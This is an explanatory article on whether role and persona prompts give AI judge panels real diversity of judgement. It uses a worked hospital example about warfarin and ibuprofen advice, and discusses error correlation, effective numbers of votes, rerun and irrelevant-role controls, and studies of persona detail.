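# Role and Persona Prompts for AI Judges: Do They Add Real Diversity of Judgement?

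## What role-prompted judging is and what it is for

An AI judge is a language model asked to score, compare or criticise a piece of work. The work is often text from another language model, such as an answer or a summary. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also lists data that needs labelling or filtering, and the actions of AI agents, among the things AI judges assess. Developers turned to AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because the older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and as the reward signal when training new ones.

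In practice a judge is a model plus a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical one. It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, supplies a question and a response, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Another common format sets two responses side by side and asks which is better. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, adds checklists, where the model works through detailed criteria one by one. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put all of this in one line:

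$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the item, $C$ is everything else the model receives (instructions, marking criteria, perhaps a reference answer), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference or a written critique.

A role prompt is the part of $C$ that tells the model who to be. For example, "You are a hospital pharmacist" is a role prompt, while "Score each answer from 1 to 10" is a task instruction. Many papers call the role a persona, which *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes as a role, identity or demographic profile. A plain judge is the same model with the same task instructions but no role.

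Comparisons between a role and "no role" usually compare a specific evaluator with a generic one. The judge prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, opens with "Please act as an impartial judge", which already assigns a function but doesn't describe a particular person with a profession, history or temperament.

### An example: six answers about warfarin

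Suppose a hospital is choosing a chatbot for its website and has six candidate answers to a test question: "My mother takes warfarin and her knee hurts. Can she take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding.

- Answer A advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, and suggests paracetamol and a call to the clinic that manages the warfarin.
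- Answer B is the same advice in one curt sentence, with no reason.
- Answer C is wrong: ibuprofen is fine with food.
- Answer D matches A, except that it puts the daily limit for paracetamol at eight grams, twice the usual adult maximum.
- Answer E circles the question for three paragraphs and ends with "consult a doctor".
- Answer F is warm, clear and correct, but has nothing for the reader whose mother took some ibuprofen this morning.

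None of the six mentions that regular paracetamol, over several days, can itself strengthen the effect of warfarin.

Three judges score the six answers. The plain judge gets the question, the answers and an instruction to score each answer from 1 to 10 as guidance for a member of the public. The second judge gets the same text with one sentence in front, "You are Judge Okafor, a retired appeals judge who spent twenty years on medical negligence." For the third, the sentence is "You are Dr Lindqvist, a hospital pharmacist." All three judges are the same model, which the hospital runs three times with different opening text to collect eighteen scores.

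Ideally, the Lindqvist run should pick up the dose in D and maybe the paracetamol problem in all six, and the Okafor run should flag E, which protects the hospital on paper but gives the reader nothing to act on. It is just as easy to imagine a disappointing outcome in which all three runs list the same faults, one in neutral prose, one in legal terms and one in pharmacy terms. Either outcome would look like diversity to someone skimming the comments.

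Together the three sets of scores make a panel, meaning several judgements of the same item that someone combines or compares. A panel's members can also be repeated runs of the plain judge, or different models, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where the nine members come from seven model families. Roles are the easy way to add members, since each new one needs only a sentence and another run of a model the user already has. Members can vote separately or read and answer one another's comments, as they do in *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early system.

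### What a role can specify

The simplest role is an occupation. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a study of opinion diversity rather than grading, uses single sentences such as "You are an elementary school teacher", and Dr Lindqvist is a role of this kind. Some designers leave out the job and name only the concern that goes with it. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents, the jurors attend to safety, privacy, policy compliance or user experience, because an agent can be helpful but unsafe, or fluent but procedurally wrong. Such a role is nearly a marking criterion, since "You are a privacy juror" is much the same instruction as "mark this for privacy".

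A stance sets which side the model takes before it reads anything. Yu describes two systems that use stances. One has a devil's advocate, a role that needs no profession, to find fault with another judge's score. The other is modelled on a courtroom, with a prosecutor and a defender.

Marking standards set how heavily a judge penalises faults. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) prints several in full. Its strict role is a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. Its lenient role is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and rewards effort. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, combines standard and stance in its default panel, with one rigorous juror, one lenient juror and one contrarian who looks for subtle failures. The stated purpose is "calibrated disagreement", so that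 a split between jurors is itself a signal.

Demographic profiles describe a person by traits such as age, gender, race and education. They are also common outside judging. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) examined 83 published prompts for simulated users and found 150 pieces of persona information, 78 of them demographic.

Some role prompts go further and invent a biography. Yao's longest roles add a life story of roughly 150 words, with values, routines and worries. *Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 1,000 invented people to rate user interfaces, each with personality traits, a thinking style, demographics and work experience. Each person also comes with a set of answers the model has already given in character, and later ratings have to be consistent with them. Wu and colleagues add this detail for a good reason: a bare label like "low agreeableness"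 constrains the style of a justification far more than the score, so a model can defend almost any rating under it.

Last, the role can be a real person. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play individual US Supreme Court justices, sometimes from the name alone and sometimes with a written profile of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leanings. These simulated justices question lawyers instead of grading them, but anyone can compare them with the record of what the real justices did, which isn't possible with an invented character.

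Most role prompts mix several of these. "Judge Okafor, a retired appeals judge who spent twenty years on medical negligence" contains an occupation and some biography. "Retired" implies an age, and twenty years of negligence cases may well suggest a harsh marker. The surname can matter too, since *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists a bare name ("Ms. Garcia") among the usual ways of signalling a demographic group to a model. If the scores from the Okafor prompt differ from those from the plain prompt, the difference can be attributed only to the sentence as a whole. Finding out which part caused it takes further runs that change one element at a time.

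In their survey, You and colleagues sort roles differently, by the job each does in the procedure. Adversarial roles object, perspective roles read the item through another identity or expertise, analytical roles turn the item into evidence that others can inspect, such as a list of clinical terms, and verdict-control roles merge the opinions or end the discussion. Role prompts mostly supply the adversarial and perspective kinds. You and colleagues also say that adding new persona names to the same overall scoring task does not create a distinct check. A Lindqvist prompt that asks for every dose in the answer, with the correct limit beside each, gives the model a different task from the plain judge's, but one that asks only for a number from 1 to 10 may not.

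### Three aims that need different evidence

People set up role panels for at least three reasons, and tend to run them together.

One purpose is a more accurate verdict. The hospital wants the best answer ranked first and the dangerous ones last. A single judge can get this order wrong because it is biased, for example toward long answers or phrasing that resembles its own, and because its score may vary from run to run. The case for a panel rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if every voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time ($0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$). If they always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time. To show that roles improve accuracy,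 the hospital needs trusted marks, for instance from practising clinical pharmacists, and many more than six answers.

Another aim is coverage, the number of distinct faults or considerations the panel raises. A score can be right while the comments behind it miss something important. The plain judge might give D a deserved 3 for being badly organised and never mention the eight grams. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, ask separately whether the rating is reliable and whether the evaluators have seen enough of a system's behaviour to know where it fails. In their example, a model judged a generic guide to fixing a login problem in two roles. As an expert chief technology officer, it scored the guide 0.4 out of 1 because the guide ignored the error code the user had supplied. As a novice student, it gave 0.8, and its only complaint was that the guide didn't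 explain the cause. One judge with one brief would probably have recorded only one of those complaints. To measure coverage, someone has to merge duplicate faults, discard any that are not real, and count the rest. Agreement with expert scores is almost no evidence of coverage.

The third aim is to learn how particular people or groups would judge, in cases where a single correct verdict may not exist. Occhipinti and colleagues give a small example from existing data, in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups have the same average, so a judge that predicted it exactly would describe the men's ratings roughly and the women's hardly at all. Wu and colleagues similarly object that a lone judge is a sample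 of one from an unknown population of users; running it again makes the score more stable but adds nobody to the sample. Only the real judgements of the people in question can show whether a judge achieves this aim.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the hospital adds the role of an anxious relative, and the judge in that role ranks F above A because F is kinder. If the hospital wants the clinically best ranking, that vote is noise and possibly harmful. If it wants to know how relatives will receive the answers, the vote may be the most useful on the panel, provided real relatives would agree.

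### One model behind every role

All three aims face the same difficulty, which is that the roles share one set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what a model produces from a given input. A role prompt changes only the input. If the weights hold nothing usable about paracetamol and warfarin, adding the words "hospital pharmacist" to the prompt cannot supply it. The Lindqvist run has a sentence mentioning the job, but not the years on the wards that a human pharmacist has.

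The roles usually share the same evidence too. All three judges in the example read only the same six answers, while a human pharmacist in doubt would check a table of drug interactions. One exception is Jung and Na's experiment, where each role holds its own conversation with the chatbot under test, so a role that asks harder questions gets different material to judge.

Role prompts could still be useful in principle. The best argument for them is that a model can know far more than it uses on any one request, and a role may bring out some of that knowledge. The word "pharmacist", for example, may be enough to make it check doses it would otherwise have passed over. The best argument against them is that a model will keep its blind spots in every role. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) raises this concern even for panels of different models, which can share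 training data, training methods and systematic blind spots, so that their agreement is weaker evidence than the vote count suggests. Roles on one model necessarily share all three. Researchers express the loss of evidence as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information.

The kind of model may also matter. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, which produces a base model. Given the words "Dr Lindqvist, the hospital pharmacist, read the answer and wrote", a base model writes a plausible continuation. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to reply in ways that people rate highly, which produces an instruction-tuned model that answers as a helpful assistant. Judges are nearly always instruction-tuned, because they have to follow a marking scheme and return a score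 in the right format. A role prompt is therefore usually given to a model that has already been trained to respond in a particular manner.

When two roles sound and score alike, the base model may never have distinguished them, or later training may have removed the difference. Occhipinti and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possibilities for demographic roles. They gave eleven base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same profiles and the same texts to rate. They then measured the probability each model assigned to each of the five answer options, which does not depend on the base model's ability to hold a conversation.

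## How to tell real diversity from surface variation

Most people who set up a panel will look at each role's scores and comments, not at answer probabilities. Two roles can differ in the wording of their comments, how harshly they score overall, how they rank the items, and which items they get wrong. All four differences are called diversity, but only the last makes a majority vote more reliable.

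### Wording, severity and order

Suppose the three judges in the warfarin example return these scores:

| Answer | Plain judge | Okafor | Lindqvist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, gives reasons) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| D (like A, but doubles the paracetamol limit) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| F (warm and correct, one gap) | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| E (evasive) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B (correct, curt) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

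The plain judge has missed the eight grams in D and ranked it second.

Different wording is the easiest thing to get from a role, and it disappears once someone reduces each comment to the faults it names.

Okafor's scores show only a severity shift. Each is two points below the plain judge's, so the correlation between the two columns is 1, and averaging them cannot change which answer wins. The shift still matters if the hospital publishes anything that scores 6 or more, because the plain judge passes A, D and F, while Okafor passes only A. It also matters if different judges read different answers, because the ones Okafor read will look two points worse than they are. If every judge has read every answer, subtracting each judge's own average removes the shift, provided the scale goes low enough to record it in full. Had Okafor been three points harsher, B and C would both have scored 1,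 and no later adjustment could separate them.

Real severity shifts are rarely this clean, but Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found one that comes close. They had six models score 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, first with a neutral prompt and then in a strict role. The strict role lowered the average score from 3.345 to 2.733, further from the human average of 3.486. The rank correlation with the human scores, which depends only on the order of the essays, went from 0.504 to 0.499, a difference well within chance (p = 0.54). This doesn't prove that the strict and neutral runs ordered the essays alike, since two different orderings can correlate equally well with the human one.

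In Song and colleagues' figures, a lenient role raised the average essay score by about 0.23, while the strict role lowered it by 0.61. Pairing a harsh judge with a kind one may therefore not cancel out their effects, so it is worth checking before relying on the pair.

How much a judge's severity matters depends on what its scores are used for. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay marking, estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and corrected for it on the other half. After this correction, some judges changed places when ranked by their agreement with human marks, but none moved more than chance would produce. The audit concludes that severity matters wherever someone uses the score itself, as with a pass mark, but it could not show that severity affects which judge ranks best.

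Lindqvist's scores average 5.5, the same as the plain judge's, so there is no severity shift. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.71. Three of the fifteen pairs of answers have changed order from the plain judge's ranking, with F and B now above D, and B above E. As a result, D, the answer containing the overdose, has dropped from second place to fourth, which is what the hospital hoped a pharmacist would do.

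### Reruns as the yardstick for a new order

But this is one run. Suppose the hospital runs the plain judge again and gets 8, 5, 6, 7, 3 and 4, reading down the table. The correlation between these scores and the first plain run is also 0.71, and D has also dropped from 7 to 5, even though the prompt doesn't mention a pharmacist.

Noise on that scale is quite possible. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on the same material and measured how consistent each one's judgements were, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Qwen 3 0.563. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These models are now old, and consistency varied with what was being judged. On summaries, some judges rated coherence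 consistently but fluency inconsistently.

An overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Framing the task as coding assistance raised that share by only 3.8 percentage points, to 25%. Without the unchanged rerun, someone could easily have attributed all of those changes to the framing.

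The hospital should therefore run both judges perhaps ten times each, on many more than six answers. If D falls in most of the Lindqvist runs and in few of the plain ones, the role is responsible. To compare the order as a whole, the hospital can use separation, a measure from *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a study of personas in creative writing. Separation is the average distance between outputs from different personas minus the average distance between outputs from the same persona. With scores, one minus the correlation can serve as the distance. Suppose the plain runs correlate with one another at 0.90, the Lindqvist runs do the same, and plain runs correlate with Lindqvist runs at 0.71. The separation is then 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19. If all of these correlations are 0.71, the separation is zero, and adding the role changes the order no more than rerunning the same judge does.

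A reordering that passes this test is real, but it may be wrong, since a role that made the model rank answers by length would also pass. The Lindqvist run improves on the plain judge only because eight grams is too much. The hospital needs trusted marks from outside the panel to know that.

### Counting effective votes

With trusted marks, the hospital can look at errors directly, recording 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right. The error correlation, $r$, is the correlation between two judges' columns of 1s and 0s. It differs from the correlation between their scores. Two excellent judges will have very similar scores because both track quality, but their few mistakes may fall on different items. The hospital therefore can't infer $r$ from the 0.71 correlation between Lindqvist's scores and the plain judge's.

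If two judges are each wrong on 30 items out of 100 and their errors are unrelated, they will be wrong together on about 9 items. If their errors correlate at $r = 0.7$, they will be wrong together on about 24.

The effective number of votes follows from asking how much steadier an average becomes as judges join. Suppose $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have error correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is

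$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

The first term in the bracket on the left is each judge's own variance, and the second is what the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs add by erring together. An average over $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

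A panel of $k$ judges counts as $k$ votes if their errors are unrelated ($r = 0$) and as one vote if their errors are identical ($r = 1$). At $r = 0.7$, five roles count as $5/3.8$, or 1.32 votes, and ten roles count as 1.37. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/r$, so adding roles at this correlation can never bring the total above 1.43. For five roles to count as three votes, $r$ would have to be as low as 0.17. The 0.7 is an assumed figure, and the real correlation has to be measured on the model and task in question.

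The formula can miss a bias that all the roles share. If every role overrates long answers by the same amount, the error correlation may not reflect it, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, and the panel's average will have the full bias. The formula also doesn't account for how accurate the judges are. If a role made the model guess at random, its errors would be unrelated to those of the other roles, and the effective number of votes would rise. A high effective number of votes is useful only if each role remains accurate, so the two figures should be reported together.

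### What panels of different models achieve

Different models are the natural comparison for roles, since they at least have different weights. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of nine models were correlated on a task with unusually good human data. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

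Over 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

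On two more datasets from the same family, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single judge beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a user without trusted marks couldn't have known which judge was best, because finding out requires the right answers. Such a user may still do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

Human panels came out at 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 votes on the three datasets. The comparison is rough because Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, rather than following the same ten people through all the items. Drawing afresh breaks up any habit that one person would carry from item to item, and ten votes have a slight advantage over nine. The gap is wide enough that people probably do err more independently than these models, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

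Rewording the prompt left the count at 2.17, as did raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. All nine judges received the same new wording each time, whereas a role panel gives each member a different prompt, so these results don't rule out using prompts to diversify a panel. Kohli lists persona prompts among the untested changes that could in principle alter the correlations.

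Using more models, or newer ones, doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten providers on the same three kinds of task. On right-or-wrong errors, the 32 models together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, but Li and colleagues show that the count depends on what the panel is estimating.

Suppose 60% of people choose one label for a sentence pair, 30% another and 10% the third. A panel that votes unanimously for the majority label makes no error, but its votes are a poor estimate of how people divide. The squared distance between its votes and the human split is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. The same distance averages 0.54 for one randomly chosen person's label and $0.54/m$ for the labels of $m$ people together, so this panel estimates the split about as well as two people would. Measured this way over whole datasets,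 the 32 judges did as well as 2.30, 3.75 and 3.45 people. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

Li and colleagues then measured how varied the judges' departures from the human split were, regardless of how close the average came to it. This gave 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50. A panel can score well on this measure because its members are wrong in many different ways. On one of the three tasks, ranking panels by variety correlated only weakly with ranking them by closeness to the human answers (0.22 to 0.42 at the panel sizes reported), while on another the two rankings were nearly the same. An effective number of judges is therefore of little use unless its user specifies what the panel is meant to achieve.

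Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. In every case they could raise variety by a quarter or more while also raising accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the replacements ranked 15th or lower on their own. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, which inflates the gains. Still, it is plausible that the best models tend to duplicate one another's judgements, and that a weaker judge with different mistakes can improve a panel more than another strong one. The same could hold for roles, in which case choosing the five most accurate role prompts would be a poor way to build a panel.

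### Four controls for a role panel

When a role panel beats one run of the plain judge, the roles may not have contributed to the improvement. Four comparisons rule out the other explanations, and it makes sense to run them in order, starting with the cheapest.

The first check is to rerun the plain judge with the same budget as the role panel. Five roles take five runs, so the plain judge should also get five, with the same temperature and the same rule for combining scores. Even without roles, an average of five runs is steadier than a single run, and five combined lists of faults are longer than one. Matching the budgets rules out repetition as the cause of these gains. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a persona panel with a generic reader at ranking headlines. It collected thirty observations from the panel and ten from the generic reader, and acknowledges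 that the budgets were unequal. The personas did worse despite the larger budget. If they had done better, it would have been unclear whether the personas or the twenty extra observations were responsible.

Reruns are a weak control because they barely vary at temperature 0, so any change to the prompt would look like a new point of view. Comparing the roles with five paraphrases of the plain instructions, still with no role, rules out general sensitivity to wording as the explanation. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, measured agreement between a judge's verdicts on outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the same judge ran twice at temperature 0, agreement was 0.91 to 0.95. It fell to 0.68 when the prompt was an equivalent rewording, and to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names but the definitions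 stayed the same. If a role's verdicts agree with the plain judge's at 0.7, that is therefore not yet evidence of a different point of view, since rewording alone might lower agreement as much.

The next step is to try an irrelevant role, such as "You are Ms Berg, who is 170 cm tall and lives at number 12." This has the form and approximate length of a role prompt but contains nothing relevant to medicine. If Ms Berg's panel does as well as Dr Lindqvist's, the pharmacy details in Dr Lindqvist's role weren't what helped. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) ran this control with GPT-4o and Claude on ratings of offensiveness and politeness in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* Some prompts gave a real annotator's age, gender, race, occupation and education, while others gave a random height, star sign, house number, pastime and favourite colour.

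The demographic prompts moved the ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and some of the irrelevant prompts moved them as far or further. But the effects of the demographic prompts followed a pattern. For example, Claude's politeness ratings moved further from its default as the age in the prompt rose, while no particular house number or star sign had a consistent effect. The size of a change is therefore weak evidence that a role is working, and a change that follows the role's content is better evidence. Schäfer and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the movement in both groups may be random variation between runs.

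An irrelevant role can also make a judge worse. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that details such as names and colours often made models, even the largest ones, worse at their tasks. The pharmacist role may do better than the Ms Berg role only because the detail about Ms Berg's height made the judge worse, so the comparison still needs the plain judge with no role.

The last control gives the plain prompt to different models, with as many runs in total as the role panel. It tests whether roles are the best use of those runs, whereas the other three controls expose artefacts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Seven models from different families checked facts about products in an online shop, each with three quite different prompts, one of which was role-based. The average error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts on the same model and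 0.34 between two different models. With three runs, one prompt on three models gave 91.8% accuracy and three prompts on one model gave 89.9%, compared with an average of 88.0% for a single run. Changing the prompt improved accuracy by about half as much as changing the model.

All 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 votes, not far above the figure for Kohli's nine judges. Yet the panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best member, so a panel with a low effective number of votes can still beat its best judge. Both accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the existing label in the product data without expert review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. An audit of 400 such cases overturned 3% of them.

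### Where no answer is correct

Error correlation can be measured only when judgements can be marked right or wrong, and some tasks don't allow this. For example, several readings of a poem or a patient's history may be defensible. Treating the panel's majority view as the right answer doesn't solve the problem, because it makes every lone dissenter wrong by definition, when the purpose of the panel may be to capture such dissent.

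Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, worked on a task of this kind. Sixteen models from ten families wrote readings of fifteen invented psychotherapy cases, thirty times per case. All of them had the same role, an experienced clinical supervisor. To count distinct readings, the researchers used the Vendi Score, which starts from a table of how similar each text is to every other. For two texts with similarity $s$, it takes the shares $p_1 = (1+s)/2$ and $p_2 = (1-s)/2$ and computes

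$$\exp(-p_1 \ln p_1 - p_2 \ln p_2)$$

Two texts count as 2 if they are unrelated ($s = 0$), 1.22 if $s = 0.9$, and 1 if they are identical ($s = 1$). With more texts, each share is an eigenvalue of the similarity table divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The sixteen models counted as 1.69 voices on average. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because texts about one patient in one prescribed format will score as similar on any measure. Vega-Barbas and colleagues therefore took sixteen readings of a case from a single model, a comparison that a role panel also needs. Those readings counted as 1.43 voices, so the fifteen additional models added about a quarter of a voice to what one model produces by chance.

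The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the single model's readings had an extra source of variety. The prompt listed ten schools of therapy in an order that changed from run to run. The sixteen models in any one run were given the same order, while the single model's sixteen readings came from runs with different orders. None of these figures can be compared with Kohli's 2.18, because that is a count of independent errors and the Vendi Score counts dissimilar texts.

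A count of dissimilar texts can also mislead, because nonsense is very dissimilar to other text. A role that occasionally makes the model produce nonsense would therefore look very diverse. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found 78 broken outputs among 7,160, including endless repetition and text in the wrong language. After they removed these outputs, about 1% of the total, the variation in dissent that neither the model nor the case explained fell to less than a tenth of its previous level.

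The psychotherapist who wrote the cases designed seven of them to allow several readings. The score should have been higher for those seven, but they averaged 1.675 voices, slightly fewer than the others. Depression cases drew more variety than trauma cases, regardless of how open they were meant to be. Either the score doesn't reflect openness to interpretation, or the seven cases were less open than intended. Nobody had independently checked the openness labels.

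For a panel on such a task, the rerun comparison can show that a role makes a repeatable difference, but people have to decide whether that difference is worth having. One way to do this is to give clinicians the readings that recur under a role but almost never appear in plain reruns, mixed with ordinary plain readings and with any sign of the role removed, and ask which ones they would defend. Where human ratings already exist, the spread of the panel's verdicts can also be compared with the spread of those ratings.

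## Choosing and writing the roles

Someone has to write the roles before the hospital can run any of these controls. It is tempting to write long ones, because a judge with a childhood, a mortgage and a temper seems more like a separate person than "a hospital pharmacist" does. In July 2026, Yao tested whether the extra words have any effect by varying the length of the role while keeping the people described the same.

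### How much detail

Yao gave 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot logs to seven models, each from a different company. One question was about why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Each model answered every question twenty times at each of five levels of persona detail. At the lowest level, the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" all twenty times. The second level used twenty different occupations, each given in one sentence. The third added a name, age, race, gender and location, so the elementary school teacher became Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The fourth added education, income, marital status, religion and politics, for about 60 words in all, and the fifth added the 150-word biography.

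Two replies can share few words and still make the same point, so Yao didn't compare the replies directly. Another model first split each reply into separate opinions, meaning statements that someone could agree or disagree with. It discarded facts, practical instructions, pleasantries and lines such as "As a teacher, my focus is...". Yao checked 398 of the extracted opinions by hand and accepted 98.2% of them. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then converted each opinion into a vector $x_i$. The range of opinion is the mean distance over all pairs of the $N$ opinions:

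$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. The distance between two opinions is one minus their cosine, and the range is the mean distance over all pairs. Three opinions with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so their range is 0.4.

Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

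| What the prompt gives about the person | Range of opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.599 |
| Occupation | 0.659 |
| Also name, age, race, gender, location | 0.652 |
| Also education, income, marital status, religion, politics | 0.655 |
| Also a 150-word biography | 0.672 |

One sentence naming an occupation gives about four-fifths of the gain from the full biography. The occupation widened the range on every model, but the effect of further detail varied. On Llama 4 Maverick, the longer descriptions widened the range by nearly as much again as the occupation had. On GPT-5.4-mini, the full biography produced a narrower range than the occupation alone. The first batch of demographic details narrowed the range on three models, widened it on two and made no clear difference on the other two.

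Yao suggests that a bare occupation evokes many associations, while added attributes pull the model toward a stereotype. That may be right, but the dip could also come from a missing instruction. The occupation prompt ends with "Respond from that perspective", and the example Yao prints for the next level omits that sentence.

Yao also asked 27 people to compare pairs of replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. They found the occupation reply broader in 38% of judgements and the demographic reply broader in 29%. When the occupation reply was paired with the biography reply, they found the occupation reply broader in 44% of judgements and the biography reply broader in 27%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the second is in the opposite direction to the distance measure, on which the biography prompt had scored higher. Yao had told the readers to ignore biographical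 details unless they introduced a new point, so some of the biography prompt's extra distance may have come from details that added no new point.

All of this concerns the range of opinions, not whether they are correct. If a role made the hospital's judge write "C is the best of the six", that opinion would widen the range, possibly by more than a correct remark about the overdose in D. The extraction step would also discard a statement that the adult limit for paracetamol is four grams, because nobody can reasonably disagree with that fact, even though it might be the most valuable sentence in the output for the hospital.

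A wider range of opinions does not guarantee more points. The models gave an average of 338 opinions per question with no role and 204 with a biography. Twenty runs with occupation roles still produced more distinct kinds of opinion than twenty runs with no role on five of the seven models, but fewer on DeepSeek (107 against 114) and Llama (67 against 75). A panel of roles can therefore raise a few widely scattered points and still miss more than a judge with no role.

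### Cheaper ways to widen the range

Two popular shortcuts barely widened the range in Yao's experiment. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 widened it by 0.001 to 0.004, depending on the model. Adding "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" widened it by 0.001 to 0.015, while the occupations widened it by 0.028 to 0.085. One-line temperaments, such as "You are skeptical, independent-minded, and question conventional wisdom", widened it a little over a third as much as occupations did.

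A follow-up question did far better. Asking the model twice, "What else do you think about this topic?", with no role, widened the range by an average of 0.053 on the six models Yao tested this way. Occupations widened it by 0.064 on the same six models, and the two together by 0.123, so the gains roughly add up. The equivalent for a judge would be "What else is wrong with this answer?", which adds one sentence to the prompt and needs no role. Yao didn't test this on grading, but it belongs in any trial of a role panel.

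### How many roles

Going from five biographies to twenty brought in new opinions but barely changed the average distance between opinions. Yao split the twenty biographies at random into four groups of five and found that, depending on the model, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Yao concludes that adding biographies is better than making them longer.

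The conclusion is plausible, but those percentages probably overstate the evidence for it. Two small samples overlap little even when they come from the same source. A group of five produced around 50 opinions, whereas Yao's baseline, a 29% mismatch between random halves of the plain runs, came from samples about three times as large. Comparing five plain runs with five other plain runs would have given a fairer baseline.

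Long lists of roles also contain far fewer distinct roles than entries. *Breaking Homogeneity* measured a pool of 997 role descriptions with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items, and got 10.4. This result doesn't give a number of roles that suits every case. If the aim is accuracy, extra votes soon add almost nothing, because the judges' errors are correlated. If the aim is coverage, it makes sense to keep adding roles as long as new ones find real faults that the earlier roles and an equal number of plain reruns both missed.

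### Stating who the judge is

Some panels do need a judge with a demographic identity. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine ways to write one into a prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signalling the group, on five open-weight models. The prompt could instruct the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or include part of an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender. It could describe the group in ordinary words, use form-like labels ("a person of gender female"), or give only a title and surname.

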